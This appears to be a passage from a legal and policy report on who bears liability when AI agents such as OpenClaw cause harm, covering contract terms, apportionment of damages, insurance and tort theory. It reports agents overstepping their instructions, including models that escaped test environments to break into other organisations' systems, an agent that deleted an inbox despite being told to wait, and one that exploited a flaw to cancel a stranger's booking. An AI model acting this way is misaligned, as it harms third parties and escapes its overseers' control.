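Tencent's QClaw illustrates how much a packager can control. Tencent (2026) launched the international version of this OpenClaw-based app on 21 April, with places for 20,000 users, and said it was easy to set up without technical knowledge. The company promised a working agent within three minutes and suggested using it for planning trips, marketing and job applications.

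In its service agreement from the same month, Tencent (2026) says it allocates models from suppliers such as OpenAI, Google and Zhipu, though users can connect their own. The app scans each skill when it is installed and asks for confirmation before actions it classes as sensitive. Users can override a warning about a skill, or turn on an "auto-execute" mode that skips the confirmations.

According to Tencent's *What QClaw Can Do on Your Computer*, the app also monitors and logs every action. It is unclear whether Tencent can read these logs. If it can, it may have to act when they show a dangerous pattern, much as the claimants in *Benavides* thought Tesla should have acted on McGee's repeated lockouts.

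The agreement leaves most of the risk with the user:

- The user is solely responsible for whatever the agent does in auto-execute mode.
- Tencent accepts no liability for actions within the permissions that the user granted, even if auto-execute is off.
- Tencent's total liability can't exceed $100 or the user's fees for the past year, whichever is greater.
- If a third party sues Tencent over the agent's actions, the user must cover the cost, and no cap applies to this.

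Elsewhere in the agreement, Tencent accepts responsibility for foreseeable and direct losses caused by its failure to take reasonable care. In a dispute, a customer would rely on that clause and Tencent would rely on the exclusion for the agent's actions. Country-specific terms override the general ones, and Tencent doesn't exclude liability where doing so would be unlawful.

QClaw will stop operating on 24 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026). The closure doesn't cancel claims over earlier harm, but users may lose access to their accounts, so anyone with a possible claim should save QClaw's action history before that date.

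AI.com made a similar offer in *ai.com Launches Autonomous AI Agents to Accelerate the Arrival of AGI* (2026), which promised an agent with "no technical knowledge required" that would soon be able to trade stocks. The company's *User Terms and Conditions* (2026), dated the day before, forbid commercial use and cap its liability at the same $100 or a year's payments, except for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct. The cap is $50 for features labelled as beta. The company's home page, *AI Agents That Can Do Anything You Can*, carried a beta label in October, so AI.com might argue that it owes no more than $50 to a customer whose agent made a ruinous trade.

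Willison also quotes the founder advertising the product as "hardening security to keep your data safe". A customer could treat that as an express promise, but under the terms, customers agree that they haven't relied on any promise outside the contract.

### An employer's liability for its staff

If an employee's careless use of an agent at work harms somebody, the employer usually has to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It covers what employees do as part of their jobs, sometimes even when the employer has banned it. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival's bus anyway and overturned it. The company was liable because he was still doing its work, though improperly.

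An office worker who uses a forbidden agent to answer clients' emails is in much the same position, but one who has an agent trade his own shares on the office computer probably isn't.

Steinberger told Bloomberg that some American companies might fire people for using OpenClaw, while many Chinese companies might fire people for not using it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. An employer that pressed its staff to use the agent could hardly call their use unauthorised. It might itself be negligent if it gave them broad access and no training.

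The agent isn't an employee, so its actions have to be connected to a person or company in some other way. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li argues it is settled that agents are tools and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. That is too simple for a tort claim, because owning a tool doesn't generally make someone liable for all the harm it does. The claimant still has to prove carelessness or find a rule of strict liability.

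Li also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in July 2024. The ruling was about Workday the company, to which employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring, although Li describes the software as the employer's agent. An employer that delegates a decision this way may share liability with its supplier.

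### When a new purpose makes a company the provider

In Europe, an employer that uses a general-purpose agent for hiring may also acquire a provider's duties under the AI Act. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
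- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activities.

The change of purpose is the condition most likely to affect OpenClaw users. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts some minor or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, such as an agent that ranks applicants by their personal details. An employer that set up such an agent would have to manage its risks, prepare technical documentation, build in human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. A small firm that only wanted help with CVs is unlikely to meet all these requirements.

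Once this happens, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it generally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. It doesn't have to hand over documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A declared limit therefore has a definite legal effect here. A general remark that the software doesn't suit non-technical users would probably not be specific enough. (OpenClaw's author may not need this exception, given the Act's exemption for free software.)

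The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, which could easily happen to software that changes as often as OpenClaw.

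Article 25 determines who owes duties to regulators, not who pays damages. A claimant could still cite a breach of those duties as evidence of carelessness.

### The rules for dividing damages

American states combine several rules, and the combination can matter as much as the percentages:

- Comparative fault reduces the claimant's award by the claimant's own share of the fault. Many states award nothing once that share reaches or passes half.
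- Several liability means that each defendant pays only its own share. This is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*.
- Joint and several liability lets the claimant collect the whole award from any one defendant.
- A contribution claim lets a defendant who paid more than its share recover the excess from others who were liable.

A few states, including Maryland, keep an older rule called contributory negligence, under which any carelessness by the claimant can defeat a negligence claim. Some states use different rules for different losses. In California, defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses such as damaged goods, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering.

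Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, suppliers who are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A packager can't pay an injured person less because a third party's skill also contributed to the damage, though a court may reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault.

### A worked example

Suppose a shopkeeper rents a hosted agent and asks it to cut the shop's electricity bill. The agent uses a skill for controlling smart switches and turns off a circuit that also powers a neighboring caterer's cold store. By morning, $100,000 worth of food has spoiled. The spoiled food counts as physical damage to property, so the caterer doesn't face the usual objection to claims for purely financial loss.

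A jury divides the fault like this:

- The user is 40 percent at fault, for giving the agent control of a shared circuit against the packager's advice.
- The packager is 35 percent at fault, for advertising the agent to beginners and preinstalling the skill without testing it.
- The author is 15 percent at fault, for leaving approval prompts off by default.
- The skill writer is 10 percent at fault, for not mentioning that the skill switches off every circuit it can reach.

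Under several liability, they owe $40,000, $35,000, $15,000 and $10,000. If nobody can find the skill writer, who owes $10,000, the caterer collects $90,000. If the author, who owes $15,000, is also exempt, perhaps under a law protecting volunteers, and the court doesn't reassign that share, the caterer collects $75,000.

Whether the court reassigns that share depends on local law. Florida lets juries assign fault to people who aren't defendants, so a claimant there can lose the shares assigned to those people. If the jury could consider only the user and the packager, it would divide the whole loss between them in the ratio 40 to 35, so the user would owe about $53,300 and the packager about $46,700. A court might do the same if it decided that the author owed no duty, because then the author would have no fault to count.

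Under joint and several liability, the caterer can demand the full $100,000 from the packager. The packager can then claim $40,000 from the user. It is unlikely to recover anything from the missing skill writer, and it generally can't claim contribution from an author who wasn't liable to the caterer. So the packager ends up paying $60,000, or the full $100,000 if the user is bankrupt. Compared with the $75,000 result, joint and several liability moves $25,000 of the loss from the caterer to the packager.

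Now suppose the caterer ignored a temperature alarm, and the jury puts 10 percent of the fault on the caterer and reduces everyone else's share in proportion. The user's share becomes 36 percent, the packager's 31.5, the author's 13.5 and the skill writer's 9.

| What the caterer collects | Caterer not at fault | Caterer 10 percent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability, everyone pays | $100,000 | $90,000 |
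| Several liability, skill writer missing | $90,000 | $81,000 |
| Several liability, skill writer missing and author exempt | $75,000 | $67,500 |
| Joint and several liability, packager able to pay | $100,000 | $90,000 |

In a state with contributory negligence, the caterer might collect nothing on a negligence claim because of the alarm.

The result could also change if the skill writer had sabotaged the cold store. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a person who is liable for failing to guard against a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. If the jury kept the same percentages, a packager that should have screened the skill for malicious code would owe $45,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

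#### How a contract can move the loss back to the user

The packager's terms don't affect what the caterer can claim, but they may change who ends up paying. If the packager used terms like Tencent's, it could pay the caterer $35,000 and then ask the shopkeeper to reimburse it under the indemnity. The shopkeeper would then bear $75,000 of the loss, although the jury had set the shopkeeper's share at 40 percent.

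The shopkeeper would have some good arguments against the indemnity. American courts often refuse to apply one to losses caused by a company's own carelessness unless the wording clearly covers them, and in Europe, a consumer could challenge the clause as unfair. But a shopkeeper using the agent for business may not count as a consumer, and may also have broken the contract, since Tencent licenses QClaw for "personal purposes" and AI.com forbids commercial use.

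Platforms that agents visit use similar terms. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it changed the site's terms to make users solely responsible for what their agents do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

### What insurance covers

A judgment for $40,000 is worth little against a shopkeeper who has no money, so the caterer's recovery may depend on insurance. Different policies cover different kinds of harm:

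- General liability insurance covers a business that injures people or damages their property. It would normally cover the spoiled food. Standard American wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so deleted customer records usually fall outside it.
- Home insurance often includes similar cover for private life, but usually excludes business activities.
- Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in professional work. Li gives the example of an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person.
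- Cyber insurance covers data breaches and often the cost of restoring systems. Li's example is an agent that leaks its own login details to an outside service.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some of these policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered an optional exclusion for harm arising out of generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that added it could refuse to pay for the caterer's food, because a language model chose the command that cut the power. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and company directors' policies.

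Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, insures companies against AI systems that perform worse than expected. An unpaid author is unlikely to have any of these policies, which is one practical reason for claimants to sue the packager instead.

Li thinks insurers will struggle to set prices because agents leave sparse records and can behave differently when given the same instructions. The first reason applies less to OpenClaw, which stores transcripts unless somebody deletes them. A bigger difficulty may be that nobody knows how often agents cause losses. Insurers can cover unpredictable events, but they need a reasonable estimate of how often those events happen and how much they cost.

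### Lawsuits over laboratories' own agents

Some of the first lawsuits over agents that break into computer systems are against an AI laboratory rather than users. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet during tests in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question. According to the Los Angeles Times, California also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

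Stan writes that nobody is quite sure who is liable when an agent does this without instructions, but that seems overstated for negligence claims. The laboratory is an obvious defendant because it supplied the model, set the task and ran the test. California's AB 316 also rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously. Criminal liability is less certain, because computer crime laws usually require intent.

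These cases could settle some questions that also matter for ordinary users' agents. A court might decide whether a company owes a duty of care to strangers whose systems its agents break into, and how precisely the company must have foreseen the attack to be liable. It might also decide whether the victim can recover the cost of investigating a break-in, which is a purely financial loss.

They are much less likely to establish how to divide a loss between a user, a packager and an author. The laboratories ran their own agents, so no customer ignored a declared limit and no packager changed the settings. A laboratory that tests its models' hacking skills also has a particular reason to expect a break-in. A settlement would set no precedent, and a trial judge's ruling wouldn't bind other courts.

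Even a final ruling against OpenAI would leave responsibility fairly unclear in a case like the gym waiting list, because the user, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic and the booking company might all share the blame.

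## Arguments over who should bear the responsibility

The law does not fully settle who pays when someone uses an agent beyond its declared limits, so people also argue about who should pay. There are serious arguments for holding the user, the author, the packager and the model provider each responsible. Several of them may be at fault for one accident. The disagreement is mostly about who should pay first and whether anyone should be exempt.

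### The case for the user

The user decided to install the agent, chose what it could reach and benefited from its work. OpenClaw users also had warning of the danger. Business Today's *What is OpenClaw* (2026) describes an early example from the project's own documentation, in which a user casually asked the agent to list the files in a home directory and it posted the whole list in a group chat. Someone who reads that and then connects the agent to a work chat is taking a known risk.

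Open-source practice supports this view. Developers disclaim liability because they give their work away and can't control what strangers do with it. Choi cites a review of the legal literature on software liability in which no article endorsed making open-source developers liable.

The indemnity clause that the developer James Bottomley proposed for open-source licences would bind anyone who offers the code as a product or component. His argument therefore applies to packagers at least as well as to a person running an agent on a laptop.

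Some people doubt that tort law should extend to software at all. The American software industry grew quickly while contracts decided who bore most of the losses, and a jury's view of reasonable care is hard to predict. Contract terms can also vary with the use. For an agent's mistakes, an AI company might promise a florist generous compensation and a hospital much less, because a hospital's losses could be enormous. The two sides' AI systems could negotiate the terms.

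But a contract can't settle what is owed to someone who didn't sign it. The client whose invoice went to the wrong person never agreed to bear that loss and couldn't have prevented it. Defenders of user responsibility can reply that the client should sue the user, who chose to let an agent handle the invoice and could have bought insurance. That's a good reply if the user was careless, but it is weaker in a case like the deleted inbox, where the user had tested the agent first and told it to wait.

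Mitchell points out that Bottomley's proposal also reverses normal business practice. When businesses buy software, the supplier often promises to cover the customer's losses, and a request for an unlimited promise in return alarms buyers. The widely used Apache licence contains a narrow indemnity for contributors, which applies when someone who redistributes the code offers a warranty or accepts other liability for it, but Mitchell has never heard of anyone enforcing that indemnity.

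### The case for the author

Chris Boyd, whose agent reportedly sent more than 500 messages, called OpenClaw "half-baked" and "glued together haphazardly" in the part of a Bloomberg story that Bloomberg Law published. Both sides can cite his case, because he gave the agent access to iMessage himself, but OpenClaw's author decided what it could do with that access by default.

An agent's developers choose the default settings for everyone who never changes them. In their documentation, OpenClaw's developers also predicted much of the misuse, and they can fix a fault once for every later installation.

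#### Charitable immunity

Choi answers the usual argument that nobody should sue over a gift by saying that American law once accepted it for charities and then abandoned it. In 1876, Massachusetts adopted charitable immunity, a rule that protected charities from lawsuits over accidents. By 1938, about forty states had it.

In *Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942), a federal appeals court pointed out that a charitable person was liable for carelessness while a charitable institution was not, and called this "a strange distinction". Most states dropped charities' immunity from the 1940s onward. Judges had come to think that a charity's good works didn't excuse the injuries it caused, and liability insurance had become easier to buy.

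*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) applies this history to AI models that companies release openly. Critics of these releases have mostly argued about whether the models deserve the label "open source". Choi thinks the label shouldn't affect liability, because the public benefit of giving something away doesn't remove the reasons for requiring care. Atkinson (2025) also wants open-source generative AI to meet the same standards as proprietary systems, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research.

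#### What Choi would require

In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi proposes three rules:

- Authors and maintainers would be liable for negligence, but under a more forgiving standard than the ordinary one.
- Sites that host code, such as GitHub, would have their own duties. These might include verifying contributors' identities, scanning for flaws, and requiring more than one maintainer once a project becomes critical.
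- Researchers would be exempt for academic code, preferably if they shared it on a separate platform.

Choi considers two versions of the forgiving standard. Under gross negligence, an author would be liable only for obviously bad practice. Under professional negligence, which Choi seems to prefer, a court would compare the author's work with what software professionals customarily do. That could protect the author of an agent rather well. If most free agents leave the sandbox off, an author who does the same has followed custom. (Some courts faced this problem with blood banks and held that a whole industry's custom could be careless.)

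This rule might lead volunteers to stop publishing. According to figures Choi cites, about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer, and few of those maintainers are likely to have liability insurance. Choi partly accepts that some would stop, but he thinks there is already too much poor code and that liability could discourage "casual amateurism" while making the main maintainers more professional. In November 2025, Steinberger was an experienced programmer with a hobby project, so it is hard to say whether this rule would have improved OpenClaw or prevented it.

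Another weakness of the comparison with donated food is that people who eat donated soup are using it as the donor intended. A beginner who installs OpenClaw against its author's advice is more like someone who eats donated food labelled as animal feed. Choi's history shows that generosity doesn't excuse carelessness, but a court would still have to decide whether the author was careless towards people who ignored the advice.

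### The case for the packager

A packager earns money from the agent, chooses the settings and knows who its customers are. It can buy insurance and include the cost in its price.

American policy has leaned this way for ordinary software. Choi describes a proposal by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created, to make the company that assembles a finished product liable for known flaws it hasn't patched. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the White House also wanted to hold careless software companies responsible, but not the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product.

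#### The cheapest cost avoider

The best-known theoretical argument for this position is in Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the most important book on tort theory in fifty years. Its central idea is that the party who could have prevented an accident most cheaply should pay for it, even if that party wasn't careless. This "cheapest cost avoider" then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

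Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that Calabresi wanted to reduce three kinds of cost:

- Primary costs are the losses from accidents plus the cost of preventing them.
- Secondary costs depend on how widely a loss is spread. A $50,000 loss can ruin one person, but 50,000 people would hardly notice losing a dollar each.
- Tertiary costs are those of running the legal system.

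Suppose a packager rents agents to 10,000 customers, and exposed control pages cause an average loss of $20 per customer a year, or $200,000 in total. If somebody spends B a year to prevent a share e of the losses H, the primary cost is

B + (1 − e) × H

The table uses invented figures to compare the options.

| Who acts | Yearly spending (B) | Share prevented (e) | Remaining losses | Primary cost |
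|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Each user spends an hour securing the agent | $300,000 | 0.6 | $80,000 | $380,000 |
| The author changes the official code | $8,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $108,000 |
| The packager closes the port on its servers | $5,000 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $25,000 |

On these numbers, the packager is the cheapest cost avoider. It could also spread the remaining $20,000 by charging each customer an extra $2 a year. Leaving the problem to users would be worse than doing nothing, because 10,000 people would each have to do the same job. The model provider isn't in the table because it normally can't tell whether a customer's port is open.

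In other accidents, Calabresi's idea would place responsibility on someone else. If a user types the wrong supplier's name and the agent pays that supplier, the user could have prevented the mistake in a few seconds. If a skill is malicious, the directory may be able to check it with the least effort, since one check protects everyone who downloads the skill. So the idea supports holding packagers responsible only for the dangers they control.

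#### Applying the idea in court

A judge won't have a table like this. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff therefore proposed the simpler test of asking which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The court would not have to make the comparison itself.

They noted that their test rests on much the same considerations that led another scholar, Marc Franklin, to favour strict liability for hospitals and blood banks when patients caught hepatitis from transfusions. A blood bank resembles a packager in that it passes on something a donor gave for free and can test for dangers the recipient can't see.

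Choi reports that nearly all American states instead passed laws that ruled out strict liability for contaminated blood or required proof of fault, largely to protect the blood supply. Critics blame those laws for slowing the adoption of safer techniques. A cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma existed by the late 1960s, but blood companies didn't commonly use it until the early 1980s. The industry had other reasons for delay, so this doesn't prove that strict liability would have led to faster adoption.

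*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's objection that courts in a changing world lack the information to identify the cheapest cost avoider. Software makes this problem worse because it can change so often. OpenClaw's defaults changed several times in 2026, so the party that was the cheapest cost avoider in March may not have been in May. The simpler test helps, but a court could still pick the wrong party.

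Choi's objection is more practical. A typical Java program contains 148 outside components, which together change about 1,500 times a year. No company can inspect all of that, and the people who maintain a component usually know best how it fails.

This is a strong argument against making packagers liable for every bug deep in the code. It is much weaker when the fault is an open port or a missing approval prompt, which a packager can check for in an afternoon. A packager can also wait a few weeks before adopting a new release, pay the maintainers for support, or stop advertising to beginners if it can't make the agent safe enough for them.

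The position doesn't help at all when someone installs OpenClaw directly from the project, because then there is no packager to sue.

### The case for the model provider

An agent's choice of action normally starts as a model's output, and a few companies supply the models for a huge number of agents. If a provider trains its model to ask before cancelling a stranger's booking, every agent that uses the model may become safer, including those with careless packagers and outdated software. The choice of model can matter a lot, since some models resisted far more attacks than others in the OpenClaw test described earlier. Large providers can also afford to pay compensation.

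#### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that companies developing general-purpose models should be liable mainly for negligence. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to pay. Ramakrishnan thinks almost any court would reject that result.

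His main reason is that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings to the public. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one kind of answer is worth $10 to the public on average, earns the developer 10 cents, and causes $1 of expected harm through misuse. The public gains a net $9 from each answer. But under strict liability the developer loses 90 cents, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it could provide the answer without paying for the misuse, as long as it had taken reasonable care.

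General-purpose models can be misused in so many ways that insurers would struggle to price the risk. Strict liability could also make the original developer pay for harm caused by another organisation's careless changes to the model.

Ramakrishnan is equally critical of the view that developers of general-purpose models should never be liable for misuse, which he calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He leaves open how far the duty should extend, and accepts that courts may have to limit it. American courts already do this for some sellers, such as car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences.

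#### Open release

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run it. Ramakrishnan thinks American product liability law almost certainly doesn't apply when a developer releases weights without a commercial motive, and that whether it applies is debatable when the developer hopes for some business advantage.

Negligence can still apply. In one example, a teenager downloads a model from a public repository, and the model leads the teenager to self-harm because the developer had not tested it adequately. The developer would owe a duty of care unless a court made an exception for policy reasons. But negligence law can also account for the benefits of open release, such as independent safety research, better privacy and less concentrated market power.

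#### When the model misbehaves

In several OpenClaw incidents, the agent did something its user hadn't asked for, so misuse is only part of the problem. Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law for such cases. First, a jury could infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model did something closely comparable to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly failed to behave as safely as people could expect. Second, the developer's duty of care would cover some financial and emotional harm that negligence law now usually excludes.

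The gym waiting list case might qualify. A human assistant who used a security flaw to cancel a stranger's place could be accused of unauthorised access. Under Ramakrishnan's approach, the stranger might be able to take a case against Anthropic to a jury without explaining what went wrong in training. The stranger would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and losing a place on a waiting list is unlikely to justify a lawsuit.

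#### What a provider can't see

A model provider often has to guess what the text it receives means. An instruction to copy all customer records to another server could be a routine backup or a theft. A model that refused every such request would be useless for office work, and one that asked about each one would tire its users. Users can also switch to a more permissive model.

A supporter of this position can answer that negligence would require the provider to test how the model behaves inside popular agents and fix serious problems it finds, not to guess right every time. That seems reasonable for a company that sells access to the model and can update it. It is harder to apply to someone who has published a model's weights and can't recall the copies, so a claim against them would have to focus on the decision to release the weights.

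Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that dividing AI into "open" and "closed" is a dangerous oversimplification inherited from open-source software. OpenClaw's code, for example, is open, but many people connect it to a closed model. They can then inspect the program that deletes a file, but not the model whose output triggered the deletion.

Ramakrishnan also sees a problem with relying on liability alone. A company that investigates its model's dangers and publishes the results creates evidence that claimants can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage it from investigating. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance. Documents such as OpenClaw's list of expected behaviour create the same problem for agent developers.

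### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

This question matters to all four positions, but nobody seems to have measured the answer. A proper study would compare what it costs each party to prevent one kind of accident, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Existing experiments mostly test one safeguard or one model at a time.

Exposed control pages were concentrated at large hosting companies, which suggests that packagers could have closed many of them with little effort. The wide variation in how well models resisted prompt injection suggests that providers can do a lot to reduce it, though the test didn't measure what the better models cost to train. The directory is in the best position to check for malicious skills, although its automatic scanners miss many of the concerning ones.

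The case for treating users as the cheapest cost avoiders is weaker for technical dangers. Their one advantage is that only they know what the agent is supposed to be doing and which files would be painful to lose.

### Whether volunteers would stop publishing

No study in Choi's long review of the subject measures how liability affects the number of people who write free software. Researchers have had few lawsuits to study. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of donation.

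American states began passing laws to protect food donors in 1977, and all fifty had one within about ten years. Congress added a national law in 1996, partly because Wal-Mart had held back donations for fear of liability. Yet as of 2006, researchers had found no documented lawsuit against a food donor, before or after that law. Fear of being sued can therefore stop people from giving even when the risk is tiny, so a legal shield might help.

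Vaccine manufacturers are another example. Ramakrishnan cites research by legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines won approval after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability. But a company can calculate whether a product is worth selling, while a volunteer who writes code for pleasure or reputation may react to liability differently, perhaps by ignoring the risk or by quitting after one letter from a lawyer.

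Mitchell, a lawyer, predicts that more developers would learn about security, set up companies to protect their personal assets, take paid work through foundations, or start charging for their software. He doesn't support these predictions with data. OpenClaw already has a foundation with full-time staff, but apparently for reasons other than liability.

If volunteers did leave, the loss could be large. Choi cites an estimate by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. In 2016, many programs stopped working after a programmer withdrew 17 lines of JavaScript following a dispute over a project's name. Neither the estimate nor the incident shows how many people liability would drive away. Most open-source projects have few users, and losing an abandoned one would do almost no harm.

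The EU's new Product Liability Directive may provide some evidence about companies and foundations, but it will provide much less about volunteers because it mostly exempts them.

### Whether victims would be paid

Suing an unpaid author often recovers little because, as Choi acknowledges, many contributors have no assets to collect or live outside the court's jurisdiction. The same was true of blood donors, whom patients with hepatitis seldom sued. Choi still thinks it matters to establish that the donor can be at fault, and expects claims against large hosting sites to be more useful in practice.

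In other AI and software cases, the defendants who settled or lost, such as Character.AI and Tesla, were companies. There seems to be no published case of anyone receiving compensation for harm done by OpenClaw, though private settlements could exist.

Large packagers and model providers are therefore the most likely to be able to pay. A small packager may not be able to, and this affects which rule works best. Suppose a small packager has $1 million and runs a 10 percent chance each year of causing $10 million in losses. A safeguard costing $70,000 would halve that chance, so it is worth buying because it prevents $500,000 of expected losses.

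Under strict liability, an accident bankrupts the packager whether or not it bought the safeguard. The safeguard cuts the chance of losing $1 million from 10 percent to 5 percent, which is worth only $50,000 to the packager, too little to justify buying it. Under negligence, a packager that buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if an accident happens. The safeguard is then worth $100,000, because it removes the whole 10 percent chance of losing $1 million, and the packager buys it. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that strict liability gives a company weaker incentives to take care when it couldn't pay for the damage.

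After an accident, victims get nothing from a careful packager under negligence, while under strict liability they would at least share its $1 million. Requiring packagers to carry insurance could improve both results, if insurers would cover agents at a price small companies could afford. There are no public figures on how many OpenClaw packagers have such insurance.
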